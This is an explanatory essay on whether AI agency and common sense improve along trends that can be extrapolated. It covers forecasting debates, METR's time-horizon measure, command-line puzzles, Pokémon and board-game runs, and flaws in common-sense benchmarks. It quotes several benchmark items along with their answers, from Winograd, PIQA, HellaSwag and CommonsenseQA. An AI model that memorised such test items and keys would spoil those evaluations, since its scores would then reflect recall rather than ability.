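# Whether AI agency and common sense improve along trends that can be extrapolated

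## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy differ by decades. In 2025, Ege Erdil noted in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all people at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus still believed it might take more than a hundred. Part of the gap comes from a disagreement over two abilities. Agency is the ability to form a plan, carry it out, notice when it fails and change it, without a person stepping in. Common sense is the ability to make the everyday inferences that nearly all people make without effort, as distinct from knowing many facts. Both sides accept that AI systems have improved at the two, but they dispute whether the improvement has been regular enough to extrapolate.

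The answer matters because it determines how a forecaster arrives at a date. If agency and common sense improve at a steady rate, the forecaster can calculate the date, and the rates people have measured put it within a few years. If they don't, the forecaster has to guess how long a hard problem of unknown size will take, and informed guesses range from a few years to more than a century.

### Agents, benchmarks and medians

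A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Programmers can wrap it in software called a scaffold, which lets the model run commands or operate a web browser, receive the result of each action and choose the next one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "agent" for a model together with its scaffold. An agent told to repair a program might open the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try something else.

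A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so early models score close to zero, and the best later models score too close to the maximum for researchers to tell them apart. The benchmark is then saturated. Kwa and colleagues observe that benchmarks are saturating faster and faster, and that saturation prevents any meaningful comparison between models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. A trend line over several years therefore needs a different measure.

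Forecasters usually spread probability over many years and report the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median alone doesn't show how wide that spread is. In 2023 Erdil's median for AI able to do nearly all remote work was about 2065, but he also gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

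Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a change would have no exact date, so forecasters use more definite milestones. One is AI that could do 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. Another is economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, compared with 2% or a little more in the United States now. Reaching the first milestone could lead to the second. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett calculated that automating all remote work would double the size of the economy in his most conservative scenario and multiply it more than tenfold in one he thought more likely. But AI may be able to do a job for some years before firms use it for that job, so a forecaster can reasonably give the growth milestone a later date.

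### Three forecasts from 2023

In November 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil debated the question in writing for three hours, with Oliver Habryka as moderator. Each had already spent hundreds of hours on it. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, Cotra at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and Erdil at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The three gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

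Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model. They estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system that could do the work, then asked when somebody would have that much, and they treated better algorithms as reducing the amount required. They differed mostly in degree. Cotra thought that AI systems learned unfamiliar things on the job far less well than people do, and that this would cause delays in many small ways. She expected developers to get around this weakness by training systems directly on the work they wanted done, but with more computing power or more engineering than Kokotajlo assumed.

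Erdil also differed from both because he gave even odds that in 30 years he would look back and find that a model of this kind had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he would more or less agree with Cotra, but otherwise he saw no other clear path to human-level AI and expected it much later. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030, when it might take 3 or 300. Erdil answered that he could not easily justify the number and was stating the odds at which he would bet, on intuition. He did, however, find it implausible that the problem would remain unsolved after 300 years of progress in hardware and software.

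They also argued about whether a forecaster should add a margin for delay. Cotra and Erdil suspected that Kokotajlo's schedule left too little room for Hofstadter's law, which says that projects overrun even when planners allow for overruns. Kokotajlo replied that the law describes a planning error, in which people imagine a series of steps and overlook what can go wrong at each. He thought it didn't apply to trend lines, since nobody halves the slope of decades of exponential progress in computer chips to be safe. But he conceded that the quickest AI scenarios look more like imagined steps, and the slower ones more like extended trends. For that reason he had doubled the time in his own estimate, moving it from 2025, which he found easy to picture, to 2027.

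Near the end, Kokotajlo described a fast scenario in stages and asked the others how each stage, if it happened, would change their probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI with the full range of human abilities) would arrive by 2027.

| | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for 99% of fully remote jobs | 4 years | 13 years | 40 years |
| Chance of AGI by 2027, before any stage | 50% | 20% | 6% |
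| The same, if millions of people treat an AI agent as a coworker by late 2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| The same, if AI does basically all of one laboratory's research by early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil read the last stage as AI that could run a laboratory more or less alone, and said his estimate would be far lower for AI that could do only the research. Even so, the table shows that the arrival of useful agents would nearly settle the question of AGI by 2027 for Kokotajlo and Cotra, while Erdil would still have thought it unlikely.

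### Erdil and Barnett in March 2025

Sixteen months later, Erdil discussed the question again with his colleague Barnett in a podcast episode, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*. Their views were near opposite ends of the range within Epoch AI. Erdil's median estimate for the time until growth exceeded 5% a year was about 35 years, while Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil had lowered his estimate for remote work from 40 years to 30, largely because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he had predicted.

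He had also been too pessimistic about mathematics, but that affected him less. In five years models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world at competitive programming, and their progress in mathematics was just as striking. He granted that their agency and common sense had improved somewhat, but far more slowly. "I don't think we have a clear trend that we can extrapolate," he said. His examples were one model's slow progress through a Pokémon game and other models' mistakes in simple file-search puzzles. In his view, models kept solving puzzles they had once failed, then failing new ones that a person would find no harder. He did not know how to use the growing number of solved puzzles to predict the year in which none would be left.

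Barnett accepted most of these examples. He had watched an agent get stuck in a loop on a web page where a chatbot could probably have told him what to click, and he did not expect an economic transformation within five years either. But he said that language models seemed to pass every test soon after people held it up as beyond them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, models had gone within about a year from scoring little better than guessing to outscoring the experts who set the human standard. He asked why the remaining weaknesses should be any different. Erdil asked how one would extrapolate such progress, and Barnett admitted that doing so was difficult and relied heavily on intuition.

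Barnett did offer one rough method, which was to extrapolate from how quickly AI had mastered earlier domains. By his count, AI mastered game playing in the late 2010s and language in the early 2020s, and was mastering mathematics and reasoning in the middle of the decade. If only three or four such domains remain, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil objected that developers had increased the computing power behind AI about a billionfold over the period Barnett was counting, and could expect to increase it only a little more than a thousandfold by 2030. He thought AI would probably master one more large ability by then, and guessed that it would not be agency.

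Erdil also said he would change his mind if he saw a clear, rapid trend on a benchmark of agency that he could trust. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, had published a candidate nine days before the episode came out.

### The no-trend argument

Erdil's case comes down to four premises.

1. Agency and common sense unlock most of the economic value that AI could add.
2. Neither ability has improved along a clear, fast trend.
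3. Without such a trend, a forecaster must fall back on a broad prior, a spread of probability that rests on general considerations about how hard the problem might be.
4. That prior leaves much of its weight on later decades.

It follows that the median date for transformative AI lies decades away.

The claim about economic value starts from what employers pay for. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of all wages, and mathematics is one input to technical progress among perhaps hundreds, any of which can hold up the rest. Most jobs, including scientific ones, call for someone who can keep a plan going as circumstances change, a skill so common that nobody finds it remarkable. According to *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a researcher's work depends crucially on agency and on staying coherent over long stretches, so AI that could replace researchers could replace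 most other workers too.

A forecaster might use a comparison with the brain in place of a trend. Erdil (2024) writes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that this comparison may be the only information available where AI cannot yet do a task at all. He estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 elementary arithmetic operations a second. A person lives about 10^9 seconds before the age of 30, so raising a competent adult takes between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. AI developers have already reached that scale. If computing power were all that mattered, AI would by now match people at everything. The brain must therefore have better algorithms for some tasks, and nobody knows how far behind AI algorithms are.

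Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find those algorithms, so in the podcast Erdil asks how much useful computation it might have performed in that time. His estimates span a very wide range, and a good part of that range is above 10^30 operations, roughly the size of training run he expected developers to reach around 2030. He put the chance of AI matching the brain by the end of the decade at about 15%. He still thought the breakthrough was more likely in the next five years than in any other five-year period, because computing power would grow fastest then, but he placed most of the probability later, spread thinly over a long time.

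### The trend argument

The opposing case also has four premises.

1. The length of the tasks that an agent can complete measures its agency.
2. This length has grown at a steady exponential rate.
3. The growth carries over to real work.
4. It will continue until AI reaches the level that matters.

If all four hold, anyone can read an approximate date off the curve.

The measurement comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed skilled people on a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes 50% of the time. The researchers used length as a guide to agency because agents seemed to fail more often at stringing many steps together than from lacking the skill or knowledge for single steps. Over six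 years, the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months. To check whether this trend held outside their own tasks, they looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real software projects, and found that the horizon doubled faster there, in under three months.

The projection itself is short. If the horizon is now H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/d), and it reaches a target H after

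t = d × log₂(H / H₀).

Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a 40-hour week takes about 5.3 doublings, or a little over three years at seven months each. An error in the starting point affects this estimate less than an error in the doubling time. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, reaching 40 hours would take another 3.3 doublings, a delay METR puts at around two years. But METR was fairly confident only that the horizon doubled between one and four times a year, and across that range the same increase takes from sixteen months to more than five years.

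METR projected that agents would carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade. To get from there to transformative AI, a forecaster must also decide how long the tasks need to be and whether software tasks are a fair sample of the work that the economy pays for. Someone who thinks software tasks are unrepresentative could accept the seven-month doubling and still share Erdil's median. But rejecting METR's measure does not by itself lead to a forecast in the 2050s or 2060s. Barnett estimated 10 to 15 years by counting domains, without using a trend in agency. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the growth in computer speed and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Erdil cites him in Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* as a model of reasoning from first principles.

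## What agency is and how it differs from knowledge, reasoning and memory

METR's measure rests on the assumption that longer tasks demand more agency. Whether that is right depends on what agency consists of. Suppose someone goes to collect a parcel from a depot across town. They work out a route and set off, but find the depot closed and a notice on the door with a new address. They have to recognise that the plan has failed and make another, and they should also consider whether the parcel is worth a further two-hour trip. None of this is hard for an adult. Agency therefore includes planning, acting, adapting, and stopping when the goal is no longer worth the time and effort.

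That may be why employers seldom test for it. Erdil and Barnett pointed out in their podcast that job interviews test abilities that vary widely between people, such as solving short programming problems. These interviews work because people who solve short problems well also tend to manage long projects well. But the two abilities have no strong logical connection, so a machine could have one without the other. Erdil thought he saw this in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 was among the best models at competitive programming but Anthropic's Sonnet models were better at ordinary software engineering.

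### Knowledge, reasoning and memory

In early 2025, Anthropic's model Claude was playing Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game, on a public stream. Claude had been trained on the many walkthroughs available online. Erdil noted that a person stuck in the same place could probably have asked Claude what to do and received a good answer, yet Claude took about 72 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, an early cave. He also described how a model would often mistake one door for another, come out somewhere unexpected, and write that the game was broken. The model had plenty of knowledge about the game, but it didn't treat the surprise as evidence that its picture of the situation was wrong.

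Solving well-posed problems is different again. A well-posed problem gives the solver everything relevant and makes clear what would count as an answer. Erdil's example was a difficult problem that the mathematician Daniel Litt proposed for a benchmark and that a small OpenAI reasoning model solved. The model succeeded by recalling obscure results and piecing them together, though it wasn't especially good at proving the individual steps. Erdil found this impressive, but thought it unlike everyday reasoning, where nobody sets the problem and people have to notice it themselves.

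Memory is the hardest of the three to separate from agency. Barnett thought models were held back mainly by their inability to keep a coherent picture of the world over a long time. They forgot even the broad outline of a conversation that lasted a few hours, and most jobs depend on months of accumulated context. Erdil agreed that fixing this might be worth trillions of dollars a year, but he considered agency a separate competence and thought models were bad at both. Long tasks can't easily show which one is lacking, because an agent that fails in its thirtieth hour may have forgotten its plan, or may have remembered it and failed to see that it wasn't working. Telling these apart requires a task short enough that the agent has nothing to forget.

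### Fraser's command-line puzzles

Colin Fraser, who writes on Twitter about the limitations of language models, devised tasks of this kind. He gave models a simple command line that let them list and read the files in a directory. Erdil described two of the puzzles.

In the first, a directory holds ten numbered files (Erdil thought it might have been sixteen), one containing a password and the rest empty. The model learns that if a file is empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. It starts with about $10 and pays $1 for each command. The aim is to find the password and keep as much money as possible.

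The model can work out the answer from the rules before opening any file. If the password were in file 4, file 10 would be empty, so files 1 to 9 would also be empty, including file 4, a contradiction. The same argument rules out every file but the last. A player who sees this opens file 10 and spends $1. One who opens files at random, without repeats, needs (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 openings on average. Even a player who missed the proof could save money by applying the rule along the way, since finding file 7 empty rules out files 1 to 6. Erdil reported that even models built for complex reasoning opened files at random until they reached the last one.

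In the second puzzle the password is equally likely to be in any of the ten files. Opening a file costs $1 and finding the password pays $3. A player who searches until the password turns up spends $5.50 on average to win $3, a loss of $2.50. Planning to give up early doesn't help. Someone who will open at most m files finds the password with probability m/10, and opens m − m(m − 1)/20 files on average. The expected result in dollars is

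3m/10 − m + m(m − 1)/20,

which is negative for every m from 1 to 10. The smallest expected loss, 70 cents, comes from opening a single file. The right move is not to play. According to Erdil, models usually started opening files anyway and lost money.

These failures happened because models given a command line began issuing commands without first working out what the rules implied. Poor memory can't explain them, because the rules fit in a few lines and the whole game takes a handful of turns. A lack of knowledge can't explain them either, and the logic is far easier than the mathematics that the same generation of models could do. Erdil suspected that a model might even solve the first puzzle if somebody presented it as a puzzle.

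A more charitable reading of the second puzzle is that the model misjudges what the user wants. Developers train models to do what users ask, so a model in a directory with a hidden password may take the search as its instruction and the prices as a detail. That mistake loses the same money as failing to work out the odds, but it is a different fault.

This evidence is thin, because Erdil was recalling posts he had seen and gave no success rates or number of trials. Barnett expected models to solve this class of problem within a few years, while Erdil thought it would take longer. Rerunning the puzzles would cost little, but nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models. A related experiment, Hugging Face's *Can LLMs play the game of science?*, does separate reasoning from the decision to act. Twelve models played a card game in which the player must discover a hidden rule by trying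 cards, and decide each turn whether to commit to a guess. How cautious a model was mattered almost as much to its score as its ability to find the rule, and all twelve were overconfident.

### The Pokémon record

Pokémon has nearly the opposite strengths as a test. It is long and mixes several abilities, but people have had models play it since early 2025. David Hershey of Anthropic started the Claude stream as a side project to see how the model handled work "over a very long period of time", as he explained in Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*. At each step, the scaffold shows the model the screen, and the model writes out its reasoning and presses buttons.

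In the first public run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still hadn't finished the game after more than a month. After Mt. Moon, it spent dozens of hours looking for the way out of Cerulean City, found it, and then jumped off a ledge that put it back inside, according to GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red*.

In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue, a near-identical game. A software engineer with no connection to Google ran that stream, and his scaffold gave the model much more help than Claude's did. Earlier versions included a map, data on which squares the player could walk on, and separate agents with prepared instructions for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. That first completion therefore measured the engineer's skill as well as the model's. He later removed these aids. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a 2026 post by people who had followed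 the streams, reports that around March 2026 Gemini finished the game with a scaffold comparable to Claude's, though it could still write its own programs for finding paths.

According to the same post, Claude Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 steps in one office building because the key card it needed was on the floor, and it had come to treat items on the ground as worthless. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. Opus 4.6 reached the same point in about 30,000 steps altogether, then spent months in Victory Road, the final cave, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

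| Claude model | Furthest point | Steps to get there | Help from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | Near the third gym of Red | About 35,000 | Text read from the game's memory, a navigation tool, a second model acting as critic |
| Opus 4.5 | Victory Road in Red | About 200,000 | Labels on people and items |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road in Red | About 30,000 | Walkable squares marked |
| Opus 4.7 | Finished Red, May 2026 | Not comparable | Walkable squares marked, a zoom tool, saved screenshots, longer button sequences |
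| Fable 5 | Finished FireRed, by June 2026 | Not published | Screenshots only |

The most striking change is the fall from 200,000 steps with Opus 4.5 to 30,000 with Opus 4.6, but Hershey often changed the scaffold, and nobody reran the older models on the newer versions. For Opus 4.7, he added the zoom tool and saved screenshots, which the post's writers thought were not decisive. He had already removed the critic. He also let the model queue more button presses in one step. A viewer commented on the post that Opus 4.7 had probably pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far.

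How much of the improvement was in agency is also open to dispute. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, observed in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model's first difficulty with a game is understanding what the pixels mean. According to the post, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 failed in Victory Road because they couldn't see the switches, and Opus 4.7 succeeded because it could. Another viewer disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 had sometimes noticed the odd-looking tile and even guessed that it was a switch, then dismissed it as decoration and gone back to pushing boulders. A child looking for somewhere to put a boulder would try the one tile that looks different. At one point Opus 4.6 wrote itself a note on what the switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. If this viewer is right, better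 vision explains only part of the improvement.

The later Claude models got better at noticing that they were stuck and trying something else, which is agency in the strict sense. But while Opus 4.7 gave up sooner, it often did so on puzzles it could have solved. For example, when it had trouble in a dark tunnel, it left to fetch an item that lights the way, although the scaffold was already showing it where it could walk. *On getting unstuck*, an essay about the run, finds that the model became competent gradually, with no single turning point. Its memory, spatial reasoning and resistance to tunnel vision each improved a little at a time until together they were just good enough.

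Fable 5 removed most doubts about the scaffold. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model had completed FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, from screenshots alone, with no maps or navigation aids. Anthropic published no step count, cost or number of attempts, so the blogger qingze tried to reproduce the result. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports that Fable 5 won the first gym badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40, using only screenshots, its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. The run ended at 2,000 turns. At that pace, the whole game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars.

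When qingze read the logs, they found that Fable 5 constantly relied on what it remembered about Pokémon, despite instructions not to. It wrote that its rival was about to choose Charmander before the rival had chosen anything, and noted down an errand 141 turns before the game assigned it. The instructions also included a warning that "a truly frozen game is almost never the explanation" when nothing seems to work. qingze had added the passage containing this warning after a smaller model wrote in its notes that no direction worked, then relied on that note instead of the screen for 1,800 turns. Erdil had described this mistake, in which a model attributes its failure to a fault in the game. Fable 5 had the warning from the start, so we can't tell from its run whether it would have avoided the mistake unaided.

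### What would change Erdil's mind

Erdil suggested models suddenly getting much better at existing Pokémon games as an example of the agency trend that would change his mind. He would be more impressed if they became competent at games for which they had no walkthrough and had to work out how to play. That would change his view more than the growth in AI companies' revenue had.

Models have become much better at existing Pokémon games. Within about fifteen months of the podcast, Claude went from struggling with extensive help to finishing a game with almost none. But the runs used different scaffolds and even different games, so they don't form a trend that can be extrapolated. Walkthroughs also exist for these games, as they do for Portal, a puzzle game that GPT-6 Astra more recently finished in 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes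 Portal in 24 hours*.

The best evidence on unfamiliar games comes from Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure and consists almost entirely of cards, so neither memorised advice nor skill at interpreting images would help a model much. The models repeatedly play the opening part, which takes an experienced person two to four hours, and they may keep notes. Only the last few playthroughs count towards the score.

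The first results supported Erdil. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published in July, found that three leading models did not improve over up to 30 playthroughs. They remained far below an expert who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Much of the trouble came from fatigue, a rule under which obstacles and hostile creatures remove cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets 15 rounds a day. A player moving at random loses 3.5 and gets about 5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 and got fewer than 8, because they pursued objectives without first dealing with whatever was removing their cards. The models also explored little. There were 32 broad types of deck, and the models used a single favourite in at least half of their practice games.

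Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. This again suggested a gap between knowing what to do and doing it. Part of that gap came from how the advice was written, since a later guide with more explicit steps helped more.

But within months, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises that researcher's reports. Finding the card was a legitimate success, since the best human player had used it too, but it let players skip most of what the test was meant to measure, and Epoch AI banned it. Even so, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since GPT-6 Astra's release the leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally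 matched the best.

Models have also begun to learn from practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, and that their gains nearly matched those of people. The human figures come from only 13 players, most or all of them acquaintances of the benchmark's makers. In its earlier analyses, Epoch AI also measured learning differently in people and models. It compared people's last games with their first, but for models it compared copies given time to practise against fresh copies told to score as high as they could at once. Epoch AI thought this might overstate how much the people learned, in which case the gap between people and models was smaller than measured.

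Results from another card game support the same conclusion. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, though *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) puts their success rate at the hardest setting at no more than 20%. Ou and Chen also found rapid improvement at the game's sequel, which came out only in March 2026, so models had less time to absorb other people's advice. Better memory may explain some of the improvement. When Anthropic let its models keep files while playing Slay the Spire, Fable 5 gained three times as much from them as Opus 4.8 did. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

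By the end of 2026, models had reached roughly the competence at unfamiliar games that Erdil said would most change his mind. The trend he asked for is harder to find in these results, because the Earthborne Rangers series covers only months and Epoch AI changed the rules partway through. Benchmarks of practical work offer better candidates. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which tests how agents learn during very long tasks, found that their learning speed doubled about every three months from one generation of models to the next. It also reports an almost perfect fit to a smooth curve, but that curve describes how performance rises within a run, so the fit doesn't show that the doubling between generations is steady. METR's time horizon is the other candidate, and it has a much longer record. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November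 2026) added that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

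## What common sense is and what its tests have recorded

Researchers tested machines for common sense long before they tested them for agency, so the record for common sense is longer. On several of the tests, models went from poor to nearly human scores within two or three years. Whether those scores measure common sense depends partly on what the term means. If they do, Erdil is wrong that the ability shows no fast trend.

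### Facts, intuitions and their unprompted use

"Common sense" has at least three meanings. It can mean knowledge of everyday facts, such as that milk goes off or that audiences clap at the end of a concert. It can mean an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology, enough to tell that a tower of plates will topple or that a friend will resent a broken promise. It can also mean using such facts and intuitions in a new situation without being told that they matter.

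Models plainly have the everyday facts. In his podcast with Barnett, Erdil said that people used to take common sense to mean knowledge about the world, but shouldn't, because models have far more of that knowledge than most people do. He also observed that models had become steadily better at intuitive physics questions, such as one the AI researcher Yann LeCun used to ask about what happens if someone puts one object on top of another and then moves it. But the economic transformation one would expect from human-level competence hadn't followed, so Erdil concluded that intuitive physics had not been the decisive obstacle.

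He found the unprompted use missing, for example in Fraser's file puzzles. A written test can measure facts and many of the intuitions, but it is badly suited to measuring unprompted use, because a question reveals that there is something to work out, and a multiple-choice question also supplies the possible answers.

Even models' intuitions may be weaker than older tests suggest. *INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, tested physical and social reasoning with short stories generated by a program. The 147 people tested generally outperformed OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now well behind the best models.

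### Five written tests

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that involves identifying what a pronoun refers to. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. In the best-known item, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

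Kocijan, Davis and colleagues explain the purpose of the pairing in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets exactly one of them wrong. The examiners choose one version of each pair at random, so such a program scores 50% on average. People score about 92% to 96% in most studies. In 2016 six programs entered the only contest the organisers ran, and the best answered 58% of 60 similar pronoun problems correctly.

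Davis wrote most of the schemas himself, at about three an hour, so the standard set has only 273 sentences. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write about 44,000 similar problems, with a blank in place of the pronoun. In one, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must decide which of them has less time to get ready for school.

The other three tests have different formats:

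- *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) asks what happens next. A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A language model wrote the three wrong endings.
- *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) is about handling objects. To separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle, should you squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release, or press it there and keep pushing? Releasing creates the suction.
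- *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to testing everyday facts. One question asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The choices are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain.

The table gives the best early model score on each test and a later landmark score. For the Winograd schemas, the early score comes from the first program to beat chance on the whole standard set.

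| Test | Guessing | People | Early model score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 50% | 92–96% | 57.1% (2018) | 90.1% (November 2019) |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 88.9% | 55.9% (2018) | 89.4% (December 2021) |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% (May 2019) | 93.9% (March 2021) |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% (2019) | 91.3% (2021) |
| PIQA | 50% | 94.9% | 77.1% (2019) | 90.1% (March 2021) |

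The last three entries in the final column are for UNICORN, a model that Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) described in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*. They trained an existing 11-billion-parameter model on several common-sense tests, then trained it further for each one. The paper gives 86.6% for WinoGrande because it reports the test's official score, which also counts results with smaller amounts of training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, gives 95.3% for HellaSwag, almost the human score.

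CommonsenseQA was the one test in the table on which a system had passed the human score by the end of 2021. *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reported a system that passed it by half a point. The system looked up the key words of each question in a dictionary, in a collection of other test questions and in ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts. These lookups raised one model's score from 83.8% to 90.8% on the development questions, while a version of GPT-3 trained for the test scored 73.0%. But Talmor and colleagues had used ConceptNet to create the questions. Consulting it is a fair way to find everyday facts, but it has little to do with judging an unfamiliar situation.

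Developers no longer use these tests for the strongest models of 2026, but they still use them for smaller ones. HellaSwag, for example, appears in the reports on open models such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. General-purpose models have not always matched the specially trained ones. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists WinoGrande scores of 87.5% for GPT-4, which received only a few examples, and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B.

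### Good scores for bad reasons

In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the Winograd challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, concede that he was right. They had assumed that because people use knowledge of the world to resolve a pronoun, a machine would have to as well.

Word associations were one way to answer some Winograd items without common sense. In another item, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so a program that knows only which words tend to occur together gets both versions right. Pairing the versions doesn't prevent this, because the word that changes is itself the clue. Kocijan and colleagues report that 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%, have this weakness.

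Zellers and colleagues found a more serious case in SWAG, the test that preceded HellaSwag. BERT, a language model from Google, scored 86.7% on it, close to the human score of 88%. They then trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, without the situations they were meant to follow, and it still scored 74.8%. When they also scrambled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. BERT was mostly learning to recognise the style of the program that wrote the wrong endings.

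Test makers responded with filtering. For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues had a model turn every problem into a list of numbers, then trained 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the data. If at least three-quarters of the classifiers that had not trained on a problem could answer it, the problem probably contained a giveaway. They removed the problems that the largest share of these classifiers answered correctly, then repeated the process. This caught patterns that are hard to see by eye. In one rejected problem, William climbs beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, and "he" is very weak. The giveaway is that "weak" and "beginner" are both unflattering. But the filter often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining problems no longer have the other sentence in their pair, so they lack Levesque's safeguard.

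HellaSwag used a related method, which replaced easily spotted wrong endings with ones that fooled BERT. This worked against the models of 2019, but later models could identify many of the endings as gibberish. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, quote an ending that recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". They judged that 85.1% of the questions had at least one utterly implausible wrong ending. On average, 68% of models' answers stayed the same when they deleted the question, and all ten models in one comparison answered the same 18% of questions correctly without the question text.

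They later ran Gemma 3 12B on several tests with and without the question text.

| Test | With the question | Without it | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 25% |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 50% |

WinoGrande passes this check, but only because its answers are single words or names, which contain no clues by themselves. On PIQA, Gemma got the same score without seeing the person's goal as the best model of 2019 got with it. Rejecting a ridiculous instruction on sight takes some knowledge of the world, but not the inference from situation to outcome that the test was meant to measure.

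### Faulty items and leaked answers

Some HellaSwag questions are flawed. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine all 10,042 public validation questions, and checked a sample of its judgements against those of two sets of human annotators. By this count, 8.0% of the questions have more than one correct ending, and in 1.1% the official answer isn't the best. A perfect reasoner would lose 1.1 points on the second group and, if it guessed between two acceptable endings, about four on the first. It would therefore score about 95%, much the same as people do. Any points above that would come from matching the answer key on questions where there is no good reason to prefer the official answer.

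Other common-sense benchmarks have poor questions too, not just HellaSwag. According to Chizhov and colleagues, Ernest Davis's 2023 survey of more than a hundred common-sense benchmarks found such questions to be widespread. In one WinoGrande problem, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the test-taker must decide which of the two are square, although the sentence already gives the answer.

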